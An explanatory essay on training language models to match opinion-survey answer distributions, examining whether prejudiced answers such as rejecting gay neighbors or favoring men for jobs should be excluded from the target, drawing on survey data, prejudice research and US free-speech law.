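# Prejudiced attitudes, offensive opinions and hate speech: which survey answers should a language model's target distribution exclude?

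## What is a target distribution, and why would anyone remove answers from it?

Distributional alignment means making a language model give each answer to a question as often as a chosen population gives it. A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a text. When the text is a multiple-choice question, the continuation can be a single letter, and the model's answer shares are the probabilities it assigns to A, B, C and D. The target distribution is the set of shares the developer wants the model to match, usually the results of an opinion survey.

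*Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties* (Jo, 2026) gives a typical example. The Pew Research Center, a US polling organization, asked Americans what priority the federal government should give to education spending if it wanted to improve life for future generations. Of the answers, 53.8% were "a top priority", 34.0% "an important, but not a top priority", 8.2% "a lower priority" and 3.9% "should not be done". A model that matched this target would choose the first answer about 54 times in 100 and the last about four times. None of the four is the correct answer, because the question asks for an opinion. *Speak vs. Know* (2026) makes the same point about opinion surveys in general, where a model should be judged by whether its shares match the group's.

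Models rarely match the distribution of people's answers without special training. In *Towards Measuring the Representation of Subjective Global Opinions in Language Models*, Durmus, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) asked a model from the AI company Anthropic to choose between a good democracy and a strong economy. The model gave "a strong economy" a probability of 1.35%, while 41.2% of Americans and 83.08% of Russians chose it in the survey.

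### How training closes the gap

Write P(y|x) for the probability that a member of the population gives answer y to question x, and Q(y|x) for the probability that the model gives it. Training adjusts the model so that the distance between P and Q shrinks. The usual tool is the cross-entropy loss, a number that the training procedure tries to make as small as possible:

loss = −Σ P(y|x) log Q(y|x), with the sum running over all the answers y.

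*Pluralistic Alignment in Large Language Models* (Wu and Bodhwani, 2026) uses an invented example in which people are asked whether the city should expand car-free streets. Half the population answers A (expand broadly), 30% answer B (expand with exemptions) and 20% answer C (keep things as they are). Here is the loss for several models, using natural logarithms.

| Model's shares for A, B, C | Loss |
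|---|---|
| 80%, 10%, 10% | 1.263 |
| 60%, 25%, 15% | 1.051 |
| 50%, 30%, 20% | 1.030 |
| 40%, 35%, 25% | 1.050 |
| one third each | 1.099 |
| 50%, 50%, 0% | infinite |

The loss is lowest when Q equals P. Moving a small amount of probability from one answer to another lowers the loss whenever the receiving answer has the higher ratio of P to Q. In the first row, the ratios are 0.625 for A, 3 for B and 2 for C, so probability should move from A to the other two. Once the model's shares equal the population's, every ratio is 1 and no move helps. The remaining loss of 1.030 comes from disagreement within the population, so training cannot reduce it.

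The last row shows that a model has an infinite loss if it never gives an answer that a fifth of the population gives, so training on the raw survey shares strongly discourages the model from dropping minority answers. The formula contains only shares, so if C were "women should stay out of politics", training would still pull the model towards giving it 20% of the time. A developer who wants a different result has to change P.

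### How well the training works

Jo ran this procedure on Llama-3.2 1B Instruct, a small Meta model with roughly a billion parameters. The targets came from OpinionQA, a dataset built from 15 Pew polls of US adults. *Whose Opinions Do Language Models Reflect?* (Santurkar, Durmus and colleagues, 2023) introduced the dataset, which has about 1,500 multiple-choice questions and gives the answer shares for the whole country and for 60 demographic groups. Jo used 70% of the questions for training, 15% to pick the best version of the model and 15% for testing. The mean Wasserstein distance between the model and the public was 0.22 over the whole dataset before training. After training, it was 0.12 on the training questions and 0.13 on questions the model had never seen.

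Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to turn one set of answer shares into another. If the answers are boxes in a row and the respondents are balls in those boxes, the work is the total number of boxes the balls have to move. Santurkar and colleagues chose this measure because survey answers usually have an order. If everyone in a population says "a great deal", a model that always says "a fair amount" is closer to them than one that always says "not at all", but under many other measures the two models are equally wrong.

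Jo does not say whether the distance of 0.13 has been divided by the length of the scale, as Santurkar and colleagues do so that 1 is the worst possible score. With that division, 0.13 on a four-answer question means moving 39 respondents in 100 by one answer, compared with 13 without it. The match is decent but far from exact in both cases. It seems more likely that Jo did divide, because the older models that Santurkar and colleagues compared with US liberals, moderates and conservatives scored between about 0.18 and 0.34 on the divided measure, and Jo's 0.22 for an untuned model falls in that range.

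Jo also got some of the gain without training the model on survey answers. Making the original model less sure of itself, by the same amount on every question, was enough alone to bring the distance down to 0.17. After training on survey answers, the model did worse on MMLU, a test of general knowledge that is also multiple-choice.

Larger experiments found similar results, with some exceptions. In *Distributionally-Verifiable Rewards for Human-Behavior Simulation*, Ma, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model about four times the size of Jo's, on 174 OpinionQA questions and tested it on 65 others. They measured the gap by Jensen-Shannon divergence, which is zero for a perfect match and ignores the order of the answers. Fitting the answer shares directly cut the divergence from 0.120 to 0.031. The fitted model matched the pooled public well, but it reproduced the differences between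 demographic groups less well than the untrained model had. In *Demographic Pluralism*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) applied an existing method of training on answer shares to four models, using survey data from 131 countries. Compared with only naming the country in the prompt, training reduced Mistral-7B's distance from the survey answers from 0.327 to 0.217 but increased Qwen2.5-7B's from 0.394 to 0.539.

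The training goal affects how often a model gives prejudiced answers. Ma and colleagues also trained a version that was rewarded only for guessing each respondent's answer correctly. The best strategy under such a reward is to nearly always give the most common answer, and the divergence on unseen questions fell only from 0.120 to 0.103. With this training, a prejudice held by 30% of respondents would tend to disappear from the model's answers, while one held by 60% would tend to dominate them. Matching the distribution keeps both at their survey levels.

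Leaving the awkward questions out of the training data may not stop a model from learning how the public answers them. In a further experiment, Jo trained the model on one topic at a time (religion, politics, gender roles and so on) and tested it on the others. In all but one of the pairings, the model moved closer to the public on topics it had not trained on. A model that has learned a country's views on religion and politics has probably learned something about its views on women too. An exclusion rule, which specifies the answers the developer takes out of the target distribution, therefore has to deal with the answer itself as well as the question.

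### Frequent answers come out frequently

Sorensen, Moore and colleagues (2024), who gave the field much of its present vocabulary in *Position*, list as a limitation of the approach that a model that copies proportions will often give common opinions "even if this response is harmful". *Socially Grounded Agentic AI* (2026) adds that unequal societies produce unequal opinion data, so a faithful copy can carry existing biases and exclusions. Santurkar and colleagues had already warned developers against optimizing for their dataset indiscriminately, and gave "matching racist views" as an example of undesirable alignment.

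Sorensen and colleagues suggest, in half a sentence, that a developer might reduce the harm by defining a window of reasonableness, a set of answers that the model may acceptably give. They borrow the idea from another kind of pluralism in the same paper, in which a model presents all the reasonable answers to a question at once. They name that kind after the Overton window, the political science term for the range of ideas that the public finds acceptable at a given time.

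Which answers to exclude then depends on what counts as "reasonable". Sorensen and colleagues count an answer as reasonable if there is suggestive but inconclusive evidence for it, or if it is "one with which significant swaths of the population would agree". They add that further restrictions imposed from above, such as for safety, "may apply".

Without the added restrictions, this definition does little about the problem of common harmful answers, which it is meant to solve, because an answer can enter the window just by being common. Suppose a developer sets the bar at 25% support. In the car-free streets example, this removes answer C, a harmless minority view, but a prejudice with 30% support on another question stays in. The evidence test does not help, because an answer that passes the popularity test does not need to pass it. It is also hard to say what would count as evidence on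 a question about whom people would like to live next to.

Sorensen and colleagues suggest other ways to set the window. One is to poll people on whether an answer is reasonable rather than whether they agree with it, since many people consider some views wrong but still reasonable. Another is to list unreasonable answers in advance. Polling could in principle exclude a common prejudice, if enough people who share it or tolerate it in private would also call it unreasonable. A list certainly could, but the exclusions would then depend entirely on what someone chose to put on it.

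The main attempt so far to measure such a window was based on which views people hold. In *Benchmarking Overton Pluralism in LLMs*, Poole-Dayan, Wu and colleagues (2025) asked 1,208 people in the US to write their opinions on three questions each, from a pool of 60, and to vote on one another's statements. They then grouped people who voted alike and treated each group as one viewpoint in the window. On gun control they found six viewpoints, the largest held by about 61% of participants and another by about 5%. This is a sensible way to find out which views exist, but it doesn't help decide which of them a model should not repeat.

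There is also a reasonable case for removing nothing. Sorensen and colleagues recommend distributional matching mainly for simulating populations and for testing surveys before real people take them. A researcher who wants to predict how a country will vote on gay marriage needs the hostile answers in their true proportion, and removing them would make the forecast wrong. The case for removal is stronger when the model speaks to the public as an assistant, although some researchers would not match a distribution at all in that setting. Halpern, Micha and colleagues (2025), who work on training models to reflect varied preferences, say in *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* that a neutral answer or a refusal is often the safer choice on highly contested issues.

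Wu and Bodhwani ask developers to separate estimating what people believe from deciding how a system should act on it. An exclusion rule belongs to the second task. *Speak vs. Know* finds that the probabilities with which a model picks answers capture something different from the percentages it states when asked how a population would answer. So a model under such a rule could in principle still report correctly that a third of a country holds some view, without ever giving that view as its own answer.

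### Five test answers

The problem would be academic if the surveys behind these targets kept to car-free streets and education budgets. They do not. Five answers from large international surveys will serve as test cases throughout:

- not wanting homosexuals as neighbors;
- men have more right to scarce jobs;
- men make better political leaders;
- employers should prefer nationals over immigrants;
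- wife-beating can be justified.

Researchers already use data containing questions of this kind as targets. Durmus and colleagues built GlobalOpinionQA, a dataset of 2,556 questions, with 2,203 from Pew's international polls and 353 from the seventh wave of the World Values Survey, a long-running study of beliefs across the world. According to Anthropic's *Dataset Card for GlobalOpinionQA* (2023), each entry holds a question, its answer options and the percentage of respondents in each country who chose each option. Those percentages are already a target distribution, although the surveys were not designed for evaluating language models, according to the card. The sample questions that Durmus and colleagues print include one that nearly matches the wording of the fourth test answer, "employers should give priority to people of this country over immigrants", and one similar to the third,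 that men make better business executives than women do. The World Values Survey (2024) lists the item on men's right to scarce jobs in its seventh wave for the United States.

The five answers are different kinds of statement, so a rule that handles one sensibly may well be wrong for another. The answer about neighbors is a preference about the respondent's own surroundings. The two about jobs say who should come first when jobs are scarce, and one of them favors citizens, which many people regard as ordinary for a country to do. The answer about political leaders is a claim about ability, so it at least seems like something evidence could support or undermine. The last one concerns violence. The share of people who give each answer also varies a great deal from country to country.

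People who object to such answers describe them in three ways. A prejudiced attitude is a negative or demeaning evaluation of people because of their group, whether or not anyone expresses it in public. An offensive opinion is a stated view that many people who hear it find insulting or hurtful, though it need not attack anyone or call for harm. Hate speech is expression that attacks people because of their group, though definitions differ on what counts as an attack.

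Each description would give a developer a different exclusion rule and a different removed share, which is the fraction of a population's answers that the rule takes out. The descriptions also require different evidence, but a survey file records only which option each respondent picked. Prejudice depends on what respondents think of a group, offense depends on how hearers react, and hate speech depends on what someone expresses and, under some definitions, on what the speaker urges an audience to do.

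## Do answers such as rejecting gay neighbors or favoring men for jobs show prejudice?

That depends on the answer, and to some extent on the exact question. The World Values Survey used these versions in its seventh wave, which ran from 2017 to 2022:

| Test answer | Wording | What the respondent can choose |
|---|---|---|
| No gay neighbors | "Could you please mention any that you would not like to have as neighbors?" ("Homosexuals" is one of nine groups on a card) | Mention the group or leave it out |
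| Men first for jobs | "When jobs are scarce, men should have more right to a job than women" | Five options from "agree strongly" to "disagree strongly", with a neutral middle |
| Men as leaders | "On the whole, men make better political leaders than women do" | Four options from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no middle |
| Nationals first for jobs | "Employers should give priority to people of this country over immigrants", with the same opening condition about scarce jobs | The same five options as for men and jobs |
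| Wife-beating | "For a man to beat his wife" | A number from 1 (never justifiable) to 10 (always justifiable) |

Interviewers, who mostly work face to face, tell people that there are no right or wrong answers and read out each question without asking for reasons. The data file records a 1 for anyone who mentions homosexuals as unwanted neighbors, whether they have a religious objection, worry about what the other neighbors would say, or simply find gay people repellent.

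### How common the answers are

The seventh wave of the World Values Survey is still the newest with data for many countries. It closed with a final update in April 2024, according to the European Values Study, a partner survey that shares some of the questions. The eighth wave began in January 2024 and was due to finish in 2026. No combined file exists yet, but Greece has published its national results from spring 2025.

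The table below combines "agree" and "agree strongly". The figures on neighbors come from King's College London's *Love thy neighbour* (2023), and those on immigrants come from the college's *UK attitudes to immigration among most positive internationally*. The figures on men's right to jobs are raw counts from the country files for Egypt, Pakistan and Malaysia, plus the new Greek results.

| Answer | Share in contrasting countries | Change over time |
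|---|---|---|
| No gay neighbors | Sweden 2%, United States 13%, Japan 27%, Russia 66%, Egypt 84%, Nigeria 89% | Britain: 31% in 1990, 4% in 2022 |
| Men first for jobs | Greece 27%, Malaysia 48%, Pakistan 85%, Egypt 89% | Greece: down about 10 points from 2017 to 2025 |
| Nationals first for jobs | Sweden 11%, Germany 27%, Britain 29% | Britain: 65% in 2009, 29% in 2022 |

Arab Barometer's *Wave VII Gender Report* found that 49% of people in Morocco agreed that men are better political leaders and 48% disagreed. Most people disagreed in only two of the countries it covers, Lebanon and Tunisia. More than half of women agreed in eight of 12 countries. In Greece in 2025, 85% of women disagreed with the statement, compared with 62% of men.

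Greeks gave wife-beating an average score of 1.5 on a scale from 1 (never justified) to 10. Even an average this low leaves it unclear how many Greeks think a beating is ever justified. The share would be half if everyone who did not answer 1 had answered 2, but under 6% if they had all answered 10.

Attitudes to gay neighbors have changed greatly in some countries. In Sweden, 18% of people would not have wanted them in the early 1990s, according to Equaldex's *Acceptance of homosexuals as neighbors*. The average in IHSN's *World Values Survey 2011, Wave 6* (2021) implies a share of about 21% in the United States in 2011. The Greek share fell from a third to 19% in eight years. Younger people replacing older ones cannot explain all of the change. Among Britons born before 1945, the share fell from 40% in 1990 to 11% in 2022, so unless those who objected to gay neighbors died much sooner than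 the rest, many people changed their minds.

However, the answers do not all change in the same direction. While Greeks became less likely to put men first for jobs, the share who said that university matters more for a boy than for a girl rose from 8% to 16%. This would be surprising if all these questions measured a single underlying prejudice.

### Where the neighbor question comes from

*Measuring Social Distances* (1925), by the American sociologist Emory Bogardus, described a seven-step scale for measuring how close people would let members of other races and nationalities come. The steps, from closest to most distant, were marriage into the family, membership of one's club, a home on one's street, a job in one's occupation, citizenship, a visit to the country and exclusion from the country. Bogardus told respondents to go by their first feelings and to think of each group as a whole,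 not of the best or worst members they had met.

The steps are ordered by closeness. Someone who would accept a group's members as neighbors will normally accept them as fellow citizens too, so the closest step a person accepts summarizes their answers to the others. The modern question keeps only the step about neighbors and asks which groups the respondent would reject instead of accept. It is short enough to cover nine groups with one card. But a person who likes working with gay colleagues and doesn't want gay neighbors now gives the same answer as a person who wants gay people out of the country.

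Bogardus asked about races and nationalities, while the card adds groups such as drug addicts and heavy drinkers. In Sweden, 70% would not want drug addicts as neighbors and 46% would not want heavy drinkers. Few people would call that prejudice, and King's College London suggests that respondents expect disturbance or anti-social behavior. So rejecting a group on this card does not by itself show prejudice. It matters whether the respondent takes "homosexuals" to mean a kind of person or a kind of conduct, and the card does not define the word.

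### What the United Nations counts as bias

The United Nations Development Programme (UNDP) has gone furthest in labeling answers like these. *Breaking Down Gender Biases* (2023) presents UNDP's Gender Social Norms Index, which marks each respondent as biased or unbiased on each of seven items from the World Values Survey. The 2023 edition, still the current one on UNDP's *Gender Social Norms Index* page, covers 80 countries and territories with 85% of the world's population. The index includes three of the five test answers, but not those on gay neighbors and immigrants.

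| Item | Answers that count as bias | Share of people |
|---|---|---|
| Abortion is justifiable | 1 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 58% |
| Men make better political leaders | Agree or strongly agree | 49% |
| Men should have more right to a job | Agree or strongly agree | 46% |
| Men make better business executives | Agree or strongly agree | 43% |
| University is more important for men | Agree or strongly agree | 28% |
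| Equal rights for women are essential to democracy | 0 to 7 on a scale up to 10 | 27% |
| A man beating his wife is justifiable | 2 to 10 on a scale from 1 (never) to 10 (always) | 25% |

Nearly nine in ten people have at least one bias by this count. In the 38 countries with data from both of the last two survey waves, the share fell from 86.9% to 84.6%.

Some of the cutoffs are strict. They classify a person as biased for rating women's equal rights 7 out of 10 as a requirement of democracy, or for answering 2 on wife-beating. The wife-beating cutoff seems fair enough, since the respondent could have answered "never". The democracy cutoff is harder to defend, because the item also measures what the respondent thinks democracy is. Someone could care a lot about women's rights as a matter of justice and still think a democracy can fail to uphold them.

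The abortion question fits the index least well. Only the answer "never justifiable" counts as bias, and it is the most common of the seven biased answers. But a person may give that answer because they believe a fetus has a right to life, while thinking women fully equal to men at work and in politics. The same questionnaire asks about euthanasia, suicide and the death penalty on the same scale, and a respondent who answers "never" to all four probably objects to killing in general. Others may well oppose abortion because they want women to remain subordinate to men, but the index can't distinguish between these two groups.

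In UNDP's breakdown, 18% of people have exactly one bias. Dropping the abortion item would lower the share of people with at least one bias from about 89% to 71% if abortion were the only bias of everyone in that group, and would leave it at 89% if it were the only bias of none of them. A large majority would still have at least one bias, but the headline figure of "nearly nine in ten" may depend quite a lot on a moral dispute that is not mainly about the worth of women. This matters in practice if a developer uses the index as an exclusion rule.

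UN Women's *Measuring Social Norms for Gender and Development* (2024) raises a different objection, that the index is misnamed. Social norms depend partly on what people think others expect of them, while the seven items measure what individuals themselves believe, which is an advantage for a study of prejudice.

### The case for calling the answers prejudiced

Psychologists usually start from Gordon Allport's definition of ethnic prejudice as "an antipathy based upon a faulty and inflexible generalization" (*The Nature of Prejudice*, 1954). Allport added that people may feel this antipathy without expressing it, and may direct it at a whole group or at one person for belonging to the group.

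Refusing gay neighbors fits this rather well. The respondent knows one fact about the imagined neighbor and rules that person out because of it. Allport also ranked the ways people act on their prejudices, from hostile talk through avoidance, discrimination and physical attack to extermination. Keeping away from gay neighbors would be avoidance, and favoring men for jobs would be discrimination, but a respondent has only approved of these things and may never do them.

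The answer about political leaders contains a generalization. Whether it is faulty depends partly on evidence, and most respondents have little of it, since only 11% of heads of state and 9% of heads of government are women, according to UNDP. UNDP also cites studies linking women's participation in politics with better results in health, childcare and other areas. Researchers can't tell from a single interview whether the generalization is inflexible. The words "on the whole" allow for exceptions, and a person who agrees with the statement could still vote for a woman and change their mind after her first term.

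A simpler argument does not depend on motives. Anyone who agrees that men should have more right to a job than women has almost explicitly endorsed unequal treatment by sex, whatever their feelings about women or their reasons for the view. This argument works better for the jobs item than for any of the others. The view is also common. Across 34 countries, Pew Research Center (2020) found that a median of 40% held it and 56% did not.

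### What else the answers might express

People who give these answers would often describe them as moral, religious or practical. In Egypt, for example, Pew Research Center (2010) found that 61% of people thought women should have the right to work outside the home and 75% thought men should have priority when jobs are scarce. At least 36% therefore supported women's right to work but still favored men for scarce jobs. Egyptian law makes husbands responsible for supporting their wives, and a respondent may reason that scarce jobs should go to people who have a family to provide for. Among Egyptian women, 58% thought men should have priority, compared with 92% of men.

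Concern for breadwinners explains the answer but doesn't quite excuse it, because the rule in the survey favors men whether or not they support a family. It puts a bachelor ahead of a widow with four children. But the respondent had a few seconds to react to a sentence that someone else wrote, and probably had an ordinary family in mind.

Preferring nationals over immigrants is much easier to defend. Many governments require employers to look for workers at home before they bring in foreigners, and the idea that a state owes more to its own members than to others is a respectable position in political philosophy. Citizenship is also a legal status that people can acquire, unlike sex or sexual orientation. The defense is weaker because "immigrants" covers both people who arrived last month and people who have lived and paid taxes in the country for 30 years, some of them citizens. A respondent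 who would put the second group last is at least partly expressing a view about foreigners rather than about immigration policy.

The usual defense of rejecting gay neighbors is that people disapprove of homosexual conduct, not of gay people. The *Catechism of the Catholic Church* makes this distinction, calling homosexual acts disordered but asking Catholics to accept gay people "with respect, compassion, and sensitivity".

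The survey has a separate question for disapproval of conduct, which asks how justifiable homosexuality is on a scale from 1 to 10. Someone who thinks gay sex is a sin can say so there and still not list homosexuals as unwanted neighbors, which seems to be what the Catechism recommends. A moral objection to gay sex therefore doesn't by itself explain why someone would reject gay neighbors, especially if the same person doesn't mind living next to unmarried couples.

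Two experiments tested whether religious people separate disapproval of homosexual behavior from rejection of gay people. In *"And Who Is My Neighbor?"* (1999), Daniel Batson and colleagues gave American students the chance to help another student, who in some cases had mentioned being gay, get money for a trip. Devoutly religious participants were less willing to help a gay student even when the trip was to visit grandparents and had nothing to do with homosexuality, which suggests that they were avoiding the person. In *Separating the "Sinner" from the "Sin"* (2008), Heather Mak and Jo-Ann Tsang varied sexual behavior as well as orientation. Devout students were less willing to help promiscuous people, gay or straight, and treated celibate gay students much like celibate straight ones. Both studies were small. Together they suggest that some believers do make the distinction, but that it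 is unsafe to assume everyone who claims to make it does.

### How researchers try to separate prejudice from principle

Political scientists have had this argument about race in the United States for more than 40 years. By the 1970s, few white Americans still told interviewers that Black people were inferior, yet many opposed school busing and affirmative action. In *Prejudice and Politics* (1981), Donald Kinder and David Sears proposed that the old prejudice had taken a new form, symbolic racism, which blends hostility to Black people with traditional values such as hard work. Surveys measure it by asking, for example, whether people agree that Black people would be as well off as whites if they only tried harder.

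Paul Sniderman and Philip Tetlock objected in *Symbolic Racism* (1986) that this measure is circular. Conservatives think that people in general should try harder and governments should do less. If a questionnaire counts these opinions as racism when the subject is race, conservatives will score as racist whatever they feel about Black people. Sniderman and Tetlock wanted researchers to measure hostility separately and then test whether it explains the policy views.

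One way to test whether an answer shows prejudice is to keep the policy fixed and change the group. Sniderman and colleagues told white Californians about a worker who had lost a job and asked how much help the government should give. They randomly varied whether the worker was Black or white and whether he or she had been a dependable employee. Conservatives did not favor less help for the Black worker, as they should have if they opposed government help out of racism. If anything, they favored more help for a dependable Black worker than for a dependable white one.

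Another experiment changed the order of the questions. In *The Scar of Race* (1993), Sniderman and Thomas Piazza describe a survey of white residents of Lexington, Kentucky. Half of them, picked at random, gave their opinion of affirmative action before saying what they thought of Black people, and the rest gave it afterwards. Of those who were asked about affirmative action first, 43% agreed that most Black people are irresponsible, compared with 26% of the rest.

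The order of the questions was random, so thinking about the policy must have caused the difference. Resentment of the policy was making people think worse of the group. Researchers who find that hostile people oppose affirmative action therefore cannot assume that the hostility came first. But the result also means that an argument about policy can create prejudice within a single phone call.

Sears and colleagues replied in *Is It Really Racism?* (1997) that symbolic racism predicts opposition to racial policies even among people with the same general ideology, so it can't be the same thing as conservatism. In *Racial Resentment and White Opposition to Race-Conscious Programs* (2005), Stanley Feldman and Leonie Huddy found some truth in both positions. They described a college scholarship program to white residents of New York State and varied the race of the students who would benefit.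 Liberals who scored high on a close relative of the symbolic racism scale opposed the program when it was for Black students but not when it was for white students. Conservatives with high scores tended to oppose it whatever the students' race. A high score was therefore good evidence of prejudice among liberals but poor evidence among conservatives.

A few questions in the World Values Survey allow a rough version of the test, although the survey does not swap groups at random. Respondents rate violence against other people, parents beating children and wife-beating on the same scale. In Greece in 2025, the averages were 1.7 for violence against other people, 1.6 for parents beating children and 1.5 for wife-beating, so Greeks do not seem to regard wives as especially acceptable targets. A respondent who answers 3 to all three questions is too tolerant of violence but has not singled out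 women, unlike one who answers 1 for violence in general and 5 for wife-beating.

Comparing answers to the two jobs items is also useful, because both concern who should come first when jobs are scarce. A respondent who would put the country's own people before immigrants, but not men before women, is distinguishing by membership of the country. One who agrees with both items may just believe that somebody has to come first and that it should be the people who traditionally did.

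### Prejudice without dislike, and dislike on all sides

Allport's definition requires antipathy, which makes it hard to apply to the answers about women. Many men who would put men first for jobs or leadership are fond of women. Peter Glick and Susan Fiske addressed this problem in *The Ambivalent Sexism Inventory* (1996). Their questionnaire has 11 statements for hostile sexism, such as that women seek power by getting control over men, and 11 for benevolent sexism, such as that men should cherish and protect women. The benevolent statements sound like compliments, but they also imply that women are delicate and need looking after, and so are less suited to running a country.

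In *Beyond Prejudice as Simple Antipathy* (2000), Glick, Fiske and colleagues reported that, among more than 15,000 people in 19 countries, those who scored high on hostile sexism tended to score high on benevolent sexism too. Men's average scores on the two also rose together across countries, and higher scores on either went with greater inequality between the sexes in income and public office. In Cuba, Nigeria, South Africa and Botswana, women endorsed the benevolent statements more than men did. Glick and Fiske suggest that women find men's protection more attractive where men are often hostile. This may be part of the reason so many Egyptian women agree that men should come first for jobs.

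If Glick and Fiske are right, an attitude towards women can be prejudiced even when the person who holds it means well. This supports the definition of a prejudiced attitude used here, which covers demeaning evaluations as well as negative ones. Including well-meant opinions also makes prejudice a much larger category.

*The Ideological-Conflict Hypothesis* (2014), a review by Mark Brandt and colleagues, found that liberals and conservatives both dislike groups they see as violating their values, and to about the same degree. Older studies had found conservatives less tolerant, as all five test answers might also suggest, but those studies had mostly asked about groups that lean left or that the left supports, such as gay people, feminists and welfare recipients. When researchers added groups such as evangelical Christians, business people and opponents of abortion, liberals disliked those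 about as much.

In *Ideology and Prejudice* (2013), John Chambers, Barry Schlenker and Brian Collisson described people who were Black or white and held liberal or conservative opinions. Conservatives' feelings about these people depended much more on the people's opinions than on their race.

So much of what surveys record as hostility to a group may be hostility to what the group seems to stand for. This finding could mean that disliking gay neighbors is only disagreement, or it could equally mean that liberals are prejudiced too. What the group's members have in common also matters. People who dislike opponents of abortion for their opinion are at least responding to something those opponents have all said. Gay people don't share an opinion, so a respondent who rejects them for violating a value is guessing how a stranger lives and what the stranger believes.

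A survey's choice of questions can hide this symmetry. The World Values Survey's neighbor question does not list evangelicals, nationalists or the very rich, so it cannot record that a liberal would hate to live next to them.

### Hidden opinions and doubtful data

All this assumes that people tell interviewers what they think, but some don't. Researchers can estimate how many with a list experiment. One group of respondents hears a list of harmless statements and says how many apply to them, without saying which. A second group, picked at random, hears the same list plus a sensitive statement. Nobody has to reveal whether the sensitive statement applies to them, but the difference between the two groups' average counts shows what share of people included it.

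In *Racial Attitudes and the "New South"* (1997), James Kuklinski, Michael Cobb and Martin Gilens tried this with a question similar to the one about neighbors. They read white Americans a list of three irritations, such as companies polluting the environment, and asked how many made them angry. For some respondents, they added a fourth item, a Black family moving in next door. White southerners counted an average of 1.95 items from the three-item list and 2.37 from the four-item list, so about 42% of them were angry about the family.

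Katherine Coffman, Lucas Coffman and Keith Ericson used the list method to study attitudes to gay people in *The Size of the LGBT Population and the Magnitude of Antigay Sentiment Are Substantially Underestimated* (2017), an online study of more than 2,500 Americans. When asked directly, about 16% disapproved of having an openly gay manager at work. With the list method, the figure was about 27%. The share who thought it acceptable to discriminate against gay, lesbian or bisexual people was 71% higher with the list method than with direct questions.

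If Americans concealed their feelings about gay neighbors to the same degree, the true figure would be about 22%, not the 13% in the survey. This estimate is speculative because Coffman and colleagues studied online volunteers. Also, in *Are Survey Respondents Lying about Their Support for Same-Sex Marriage?* (2016), Jeffrey Lax, Justin Phillips and Alissa Stollwerk found no sign that Americans were lying about same-sex marriage. People may feel that opposing gay marriage is a respectable political position but that objecting to a gay boss is not.

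People can also hide tolerance. Where nearly everyone condemns homosexuality, a tolerant person may name homosexuals as unwanted neighbors to be safe, particularly with relatives in the room. UNDP cites research from Saudi Arabia in which most married men privately supported women working outside the home, and other evidence that people underestimate men's support for women's rights. Afrobarometer (2025) describes similar difficulties in asking Africans directly about abortion, because it is stigmatized. The true gap between Sweden and Nigeria is probably still enormous, but it may be smaller than the 87 points in the data.

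Response formats also distort the results. On men's right to jobs, 25% of Malaysians chose the neutral option. The item on political leaders has no such option, so neutral people have to take a side or refuse to answer. The worldwide figures of 49% for leaders and 46% for jobs are therefore not quite comparable. On all three agree-or-disagree items, the test answer is to agree, so respondents who politely agree with whatever the interviewer reads out will look more prejudiced than they are.

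Some national results are hard to believe. According to the 2017 to 2022 figures in Equaldex's *Full Survey Results*, 41% of Pakistanis would not want gay neighbors, compared with 77% in Bangladesh and 60% in Malaysia. That would make Pakistan about as tolerant as Taiwan on this question, although Pakistan criminalizes gay sex and 85% of its respondents put men first for jobs. The result may have a real explanation, or it may come from problems with translation, interviewing or data entry.

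This question has had data entry errors before. In 2013, a *Washington Post* map of racial tolerance showed more than 70% of people in Hong Kong rejecting neighbors of another race. Someone had reversed the codes for "mentioned" and "not mentioned", and the true share was under 30%. The same mistake would turn 59% into 41%, but it is only a guess that this happened with Pakistan's data.

In other countries, the answer is missing. King's College London has a figure for Iran on immigrants as neighbors but none on homosexuals. IHSN's *Neighbours* shows that nearly a tenth of all respondents in the fifth wave were never asked about homosexuals. Where the question wasn't asked, a developer has no survey answers to use as a target distribution.

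### What an answer reveals about the person who gave it

A survey answer is good evidence of what someone will endorse in front of an interviewer, but much weaker evidence of their motive. How weak depends on the country as well as the question. A Swede who rejects gay neighbors disagrees with 98% of Swedes, which calls for a personal explanation, most likely strong dislike. A Nigerian who gives the same answer agrees with nearly everyone in Nigeria and may never have thought much about it. That doesn't make the Nigerian's view less prejudiced, since a whole society can share a prejudice, but it does mean we learn less about that person from the answer.

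A person's other answers help show whether an answer reflects prejudice. Only 13% of Nigerians would not want neighbors of a different religion, so at least 76% reject gay neighbors but accept neighbors of another faith. Most Nigerians who reject gay neighbors therefore object to homosexuality specifically, rather than to outsiders in general. It would take further questions to find out whether they could live peacefully beside a gay couple whose conduct they thought sinful.

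Of the five test answers, the one that gives men more right to jobs is the clearest case of prejudice, because the statement itself calls for unequal treatment. The one about political leaders comes next because it ranks women lower as a group, although a person can hold it as a loose, correctable belief about averages. Rejecting gay neighbors probably reflects prejudice in most cases, especially where few people do it, but the yes/no format hides the exceptions. Preferring nationals for jobs is weak evidence of prejudice on its own, since so many people hold it as an ordinary view about what a country owes its citizens. A person who thinks wife-beating can be justified may or may not look down on women, but prejudice is not the main problem with that answer.

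## When does the law treat an opinion about a group as hatred or incitement?

The law differs sharply between countries. American courts generally punish hateful opinions only when the speaker is trying to provoke immediate violence or other lawbreaking. In Finland, publishing a text that insults a group can be a crime. Most other democracies fall in between. None of them punishes prejudice itself, so a person who despises immigrants but never says so commits no offense.

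### The American rule

The American rule comes from *Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969). Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally. In the films, hooded men burned a cross, and Brandenburg said there might have to be some "revengeance" if the government went on suppressing white people. He also said that Black people should go back to Africa and Jews to Israel. An Ohio court fined him $1,000 and sentenced him to between one and ten years in prison for advocating violence as a means of political reform.

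The US Supreme Court overturned the conviction and struck down the Ohio law. It held that a state may punish someone for advocating force or lawbreaking only if the advocacy is "directed to inciting or producing imminent lawless action" and is likely to succeed. Four years later, in *Hess v. Indiana*, the court threw out the conviction of an antiwar protester who had said the crowd would take the street "later", because he was not calling for imminent action.

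Whether speech is hateful does not matter under this test. *Snyder v. Phelps* (2011) concerned members of a Kansas church who picketed near a marine's funeral with signs saying that God hated gay people and thanking God for dead soldiers. A jury awarded the marine's father nearly $11 million, but the Supreme Court ruled 8–1 that the church owed nothing, because it had spoken about public issues on public land.

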